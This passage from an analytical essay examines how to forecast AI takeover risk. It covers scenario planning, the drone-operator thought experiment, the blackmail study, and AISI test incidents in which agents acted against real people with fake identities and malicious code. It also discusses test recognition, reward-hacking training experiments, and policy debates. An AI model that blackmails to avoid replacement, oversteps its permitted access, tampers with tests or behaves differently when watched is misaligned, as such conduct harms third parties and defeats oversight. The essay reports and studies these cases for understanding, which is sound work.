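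These arguments differ on what happens when a step fails. The sceptic assumes that an AI is beaten once its plan breaks down, although it might try something else or another AI might succeed later. Soares's argument assumes that one failure by the people trying to control AI is enough for disaster, although they might notice it in time to recover. Cappelen and colleagues' four survival stories combine the two patterns, because disaster requires all four to fail, but a story such as reliable oversight may itself need many things to keep going right.

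A forecaster can guard against both errors by estimating the chance of takeover and the chance of avoiding it separately, with equal attention to how each might happen. Someone who gets 11% for takeover from one list of steps and 11% for avoiding it from another has left 78% unaccounted for. This gap shows that at least one list is missing a lot, though it doesn't reveal the correct figure.

### Using several futures to test a plan

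Scenario planning depends less on how probable each story is. Planners describe several incompatible futures and ask how a plan would do in each. According to Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning*, the physicist Herman Kahn pioneered the method in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, where it grew out of military strategy. Pierre Wack, who called it the "gentle art of reperceiving", later developed it for business at the oil company Shell.

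In the early 1970s, most oil companies expected demand to keep growing steadily and prices to stay low. Wack's group at Shell also described futures in which the oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices jumped. Prices did jump in 1973, and Shell became famous for having considered the possibility beforehand. The scenarios were meant to stop managers from relying entirely on one official future, and they could do this even if nobody knew which future was most likely.

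Suppose a town is deciding where to build a hospital, and one site floods if the river rises by two metres. The planners may overestimate the chance of such a flood because they have pictured it vividly. That error does no harm if a site on higher ground costs the same, but if the higher site costs twice as much, the planners need to estimate how likely the flood is. They also need some idea of probability to decide which futures are worth considering.

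The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* applies this method to AI policy. Its five scenarios differ mainly in whether AI quickly automates AI research or progress is gradual, and in whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings. The Centre chose the scenarios partly for their variety, so that policymakers could test policies against them, whereas *AI 2027* mainly follows the course its authors thought most likely.

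We can use two of the scenarios to test a policy on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In one ending of "Plateau", open models keep prices low and AI becomes widely available. In the other, a group removes the safeguards from a powerful open model, and criminals use the altered versions to attack small companies and local governments. Those attacks are a reason to consider restricting open models, but in "Big AI" the United States moves towards restrictions after a series of crises over faked images and recordings, and a few companies end up with most of the power. The Centre concludes that open models are valuable but require strong defences against misuse. That policy makes sense in both scenarios, so we don't have to decide which is more likely.

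"Plateau" assumes that progress in AI capabilities has largely levelled off by late 2026. That has not happened, so the assumption fails as a forecast. The scenario's lesson about open models still holds, because criminals could remove a model's safeguards whether or not progress had slowed. But the Centre for Future Generations also concludes that scenarios without major disruption are unlikely. That is a forecast, so it needs evidence about AI and its use.

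### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

Experienced people disagree about whether scenario planning works. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, call it "critical for strategists" in a time of wars, new technology and climate risk. Molitor (2009), in *Scenarios*, could not recall a scenario exercise in his some fifty years as a forecaster that had been worth the time and effort. Shell's success is weak evidence that the method works, because a company whose scenarios had missed the oil shock would not have become the standard example.

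Planning and forecasting are different tasks. *Using scenarios to forecast outcomes of a refugee crisis* (Wicke et al., 2019) notes that intelligence analysts learn separate techniques for generating scenarios and for predicting what will happen. The review *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* compares scenario planning with expert judgement, statistical forecasting and prediction markets, and finds problems with all of them. So the weaknesses of scenarios don't show that organizations would prepare better for a rare disaster by relying on forecasts.

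There is better evidence that a little training can make scenarios less misleading. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a four-year forecasting project that gave participants less than an hour of training a year, in either probability or scenario development. Collins calls it a rare exception to the generally weak evidence that training people to overcome their biases improves their decisions. The scenario training taught forecasters to consider best and worst cases and to make sure their probabilities added up to 100%, which Tetlock's experts had failed to do. But the project measured forecasts, and a more accurate forecaster doesn't necessarily make better plans. To test whether scenarios improve plans, researchers would have to give similar organizations the same decision, have only some use scenarios, and compare how their choices turned out.

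## Imagined, staged and real AI accidents

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone test in which a human operator had the final say over each strike. He said that the drone got points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, so when the operator told it to hold fire, it killed the operator. Its trainers then took away points for killing the operator, he said, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

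The Royal Aeronautical Society, which held the conference, published this account, and it spread through social media and the news. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke". The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reports that he called the simulation a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military and said the Air Force had never tested an armed AI in this way. Full Fact had no details of who devised it (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023).

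Hamilton stood by the lesson, saying that the Air Force didn't need to run the experiment to see that this was a "plausible outcome". *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) also reports that he still thought the scenario possible. But after the correction, a sceptic only has to check the reasoning in a thought experiment, rather than explain the result of a real simulation.

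Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids four of the strikes. An obedient drone gets 60 points. If the drone may fire whenever nobody tells it to stop, killing the operator first raises its score to 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator lowers that score to 50, but destroying the tower still yields 100. The second half of the story therefore correctly illustrates how penalizing one harmful action can leave another just as attractive.

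The outcome changes if the drone needs a "yes" before every strike, because it then can't earn more points after killing its operator or cutting off communication. Hamilton's version is unclear on this, since the human gives the final approval, yet the drone fires on the human without it. The War Zone's reporter also wondered why the designers would subtract points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible. By the test used on Stevin's chain, the story supports a claim about systems that are allowed to act unless someone stops them, but not about all armed drones with a human operator.

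An imagined accident can explain a mechanism or support the claim that such an accident is possible, if its steps are sound. In a staged test, researchers put a real AI model in an invented situation and record what it does, so the AI's behavior is not invented. A real accident also shows that the situation can arise without anyone inventing it. But estimating how often such accidents happen requires counting the occasions when nothing went wrong.

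### The blackmail study

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues staged a scenario similar to the drone story, set in an office. They tested 16 models from several developers. Each model managed email for an invented company and had a goal, such as promoting American industry. It learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. The model could send emails without anyone's approval, and nobody suggested blackmail to it.

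In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Some other models did so much less often. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

The team also varied the reasons a model might have for blackmail. In the control condition, the company's plans were consistent with the model's goal and nobody threatened to replace it. No model blackmailed anyone in that condition, so discovering the affair was not enough by itself to cause blackmail. Some models did blackmail someone when there was only a goal conflict or only a threat of replacement.

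Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that they had seen no such behaviour in real use. They also acknowledged that they had deliberately left the models few alternatives to failing at their goal or doing harm, and that putting the important facts close together may have made blackmail an unusually obvious option. A real inbox would contain thousands of irrelevant messages, and a worried employee could usually complain to somebody.

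### What chimpanzees have to do with it

A month later, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticized this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. They compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s.

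A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers remembered such moments and didn't ask how often apt combinations would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped his own chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to talk, eventually recorded and counted everything. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange, which suggested that he had learned to keep signing until he got one.

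Summerfield and colleagues found similar problems in AI research. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle designed to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web on the model's behalf. As with Hamilton's drone, people who retold the story credited the AI with more initiative than it had shown.

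Summerfield and colleagues also wanted better comparisons. In one study, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. This shows that the model can hide knowledge, but we would also expect a model that follows instructions to do this. In other studies, a model gets two conflicting goals and sometimes chooses the one described in sinister terms. They suggest that a model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better, and that this would not alarm anyone.

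Critics of the blackmail study mainly object that the researchers closed off other ways to reach the model's goal and put the model under strong pressure. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in a less contrived situation. The critics compare the model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster tells us nothing about how he behaves at home.

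A researcher who had worked on several of the criticized studies, including the one on blackmail, agreed with much of this but argued that the need for controls depends on the purpose of the test. Controls are essential for estimating how likely a model is to misbehave, but they matter less for finding out whether its safety training ever fails, just as a locksmith only has to open a safe once to show that it isn't secure. The researcher added that the blackmail study had stated its artificial setup prominently, not just in an appendix.

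This seems a good defence of the study, though it also means that 96% shouldn't be read as a forecast. The dessert comparison is weaker than it looks, because developers train models to refuse to blackmail people but not to be loyal to a dessert. If a model doesn't refuse consistently, the training has failed in that case, whatever the cause.

The comparison with an actor is a harder problem. The researcher replied that if a model plays characters, the character's aims still matter, because most users deal with the same one, the helpful assistant. An email that threatens an executive can also do harm even if the model that sends it is only playing a part. But the part affects how we should expect the model to behave elsewhere. If it threatened the executive because the emails read like the start of a thriller, we should expect less blackmail from it in an office where the emails were routine.

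### Tests that reached real people

In July 2026, AISI's own testers got an unscripted result when they asked AI agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says such tests were run under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that in 10 of 122 runs an agent left the exercise and took action against real people or organizations. Testers counted 19 such actions and traced 17 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the best-known case, an agent used fake identities to try to persuade a real software developer to accept malicious code. AISI doesn't think anyone was harmed.

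This answers part of the criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*, because nobody had written a story in which attacking outsiders was the obvious next step. The setup still had some influence. The tasks were nearly impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards unusual methods, and the instructions didn't specifically forbid using the open internet or deceiving people. A fair comparison would require repeating the challenge with easier tasks or clearer rules.

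Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests built by an outside company. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the system to the open internet. A model can therefore do real damage while following instructions that describe a simulation. The harm in such a case is good evidence that the test was unsafe, but weaker evidence about what the model would do if it knew the targets were real.

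The frequency of incidents depends heavily on the conditions. Anthropic found the first three in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly one in 47,000. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI, or about one in five. The comparison is rough because the tests involved different models, the first search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, and Claude may not have had internet access in many of the 141,000 transcripts. Still, the gap is too large to treat either figure as the general rate at which models misbehave.

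Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the company's own operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Better security would fix the faulty connection but not the two problems with the models.

### Whether a model knows it is in a test

A model that treats a staged test as fiction may behave differently in real situations. AISI said it could not yet be certain how far its agents had believed the scenario was fictional, and called the evidence so far "a mixed picture".

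Lynch and colleagues looked into this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. So tests that look artificial may make a model seem safer than it is. But the researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached, so something else about a run might have led it both to call the situation real and to choose blackmail.

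Summerfield and colleagues were unconvinced by another kind of evidence, in which models sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. A program that can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones can't necessarily tell whether its own computer is indoors. That objection to those experiments is fair, but it is less persuasive against the later tests of Claude Fable 5.2, which cheated far less on one task when the prompt mentioned a test of AI agents. In that case the model's own behaviour changed, although the same words might also have signalled that cheating was unwelcome.

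XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared. The two organizations disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because training had improved them or because they were more likely to notice that they were being tested. Improvement from training would also benefit users, but good behaviour that depended on recognizing a test might disappear in ordinary use.

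### From test results to actual risk

To get from a staged test to a number of accidents, we need at least three quantities:

expected accidents = N × f × b

- N is the number of times people use the model.
- f is the fraction of those uses in which the dangerous situation arises.
- b is how often the model does the harmful thing when the situation is real.

Suppose that people use a model a billion times and that one use in ten million resembles the blackmail story, which makes 100 dangerous situations. If the 96% rate carried over, we would expect 96 cases of blackmail, and if the real rate were 5%, we would expect five. The researchers measured the blackmail rate only for an invented company. They deliberately chose a rare kind of situation, and the study wasn't designed to measure how often such situations occur.

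The risk of a catastrophe is harder to estimate, because no one can count past cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) instead makes an argument with four main claims: that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm, that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that safeguards would probably stop much of what remains. Staged tests provide evidence mainly about the second and third claims. The company also relies on its experience with earlier models and its knowledge of how it trained the current ones. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

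According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument about misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought "low" was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

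Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if misaligned models can recognize when they are being tested. Suppose that before testing there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that a well-aligned model always passes. If the tests catch nine out of ten misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance to about 1%. If they catch only three in ten because the others recognize the tests, a pass lowers it only to about 7%. The test report would look the same in both cases, so judging the risk requires evidence about the tests as well as the model, for example from trying the tests on models that researchers have deliberately misaligned.

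METR's reason for agreeing is also temporary. It depends on what models can't do, so it will stop holding as they improve, even if their behaviour in tests stays the same. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made Jurkovic and colleagues think the company's monitoring was weaker than an outsider would conclude from the public evidence.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers say that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

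### Stories about hostile AI as training data

Developers train language models on text that includes science fiction and essays about AI takeover. Some researchers worry that a model could learn from these works how an AI is supposed to behave. If so, a scenario written as a warning could make the events it describes slightly more likely.

In January 2025 Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents that said Claude often cheats to get a high score, and another on documents that said it rarely does. The documents discussed cheating without demonstrating it. The first copy became somewhat more likely to flatter users and to reason about getting high scores, and it occasionally tampered with the tests for its code. Further training like that given to commercial models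 removed the most severe behaviour, but some subtler effects could remain.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made a model choose harmful actions more often in written scenarios. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these differences without removing them.

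These experiments are good evidence that training on text about AI can affect how models behave. They don't show how much *AI 2027* or the paperclip story has contributed to the behaviour of any commercial model. The researchers added concentrated batches of documents, whereas a published story is a tiny part of a real training set. The models that Tice and colleagues trained were also far smaller than the leading ones, and they answered questions about scenarios rather than acting in them.

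The results don't make a strong case for keeping quiet about AI risk. Developers can filter their training data or add accounts of AI systems that behave well, and *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that adding such accounts can have a large effect. Not publishing would do more harm than publishing, since people can't prepare for a danger they have never heard of.

### How takeover stories affect policy

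In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that stories about superintelligence have too much political influence and draw attention away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant automated surveillance. He points to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned labour and discrimination but placed its strictest requirements on developers of very large models.

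Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) give further examples in *AI going rogue?*. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. The Center for AI Safety, which had published that warning, helped draft a California bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for some harms. The review covers 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and criticizes many of them for making bold claims with little support and for neglecting politics, infrastructure and the power of large companies.

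Such examples show that politicians use these ideas, but not that the ideas decided the policy. California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Bareis and colleagues also seem mistaken in listing the investor Marc Andreessen among people whose ties to Vice President Vance helped bring existential risk into American policymaking, since Andreessen has campaigned against regulation based on fears of that risk.

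*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* with texts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's present harms. MIRI calls for an international halt or strict controls, Andreessen sees regulation as an obstacle to progress, and DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three narratives make the future of AI seem fixed, which narrows the choices governments consider.

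The comparison shows clearly how a picture of the future can favour a particular policy. The claim that all three treat the future as fixed is less convincing, because Oldenburg and Papyshev say that DAIR regards AI as something people can reshape or reject. With one text for each group, they also can't show what governments would have done without these stories.

In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published a more direct test of whether stories of catastrophe distract people. They ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about them, but no less worried about AI's immediate harms. That counts against a simple version of O'Sullivan's claim, in which fear of the future crowds out concern about the present. But legislators have limited time and money, so their priorities could shift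 even if the public's don't.

### When people heed a warning

Influence on policy makes a warning harder to score. Someone who says that there is a 30% chance of an AI takeover unless governments act has made a forecast about a world in which they don't act. Let s be the risk if people ignore the warning, r the risk if they heed it and q the chance that they heed it. The overall risk is then

P(takeover) = (1 − q)s + qr

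If the risk of a takeover is 30% when governments do nothing and 2% when they act, and there is a 90% chance that they act, the overall risk is 4.8%. Someone who warns of a takeover can therefore consistently say both "30% if we do nothing" and "about 5%". If governments do act and no takeover follows, the outcome is evidence about the 2% estimate and almost no evidence about the 30% estimate. Counting it as a miss for the 30% forecast would be like saying a doctor was wrong about the danger of an untreated infection because the patient took antibiotics and recovered.

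An author could abuse this by claiming afterwards that any small reform counted as heeding the warning. To prevent that, the author should say in advance which actions would lower the risk, and by roughly how much. If governments take none of those actions, the forecast for an unheeded warning applies, and later events can provide evidence against it.

Sometimes we can compare people who heeded a warning with others who didn't. Before 2000, programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail. Companies and governments spent enormous sums on repairs, and little went wrong. Critics pointed out that Italy and Russia had spent far less and also had few problems. Defenders could reply that those countries depended less on computers or benefited from software that others had already repaired. This comparison is hard to interpret, and no such comparison would be possible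 for an AI takeover of the whole world, because every country would share the same outcome.

Warnings about smaller accidents are easier to check. Since the incidents of July 2026, AISI no longer gives agents open internet access by default. Trouble-free tests after that change wouldn't show that the earlier concern was exaggerated, because the agents would have had fewer chances to reach anyone. Researchers could repeat the original challenge with a realistic simulated internet that connects to nobody, and see whether the behaviour returns. They would then have to check whether the agents had noticed that it was simulated.
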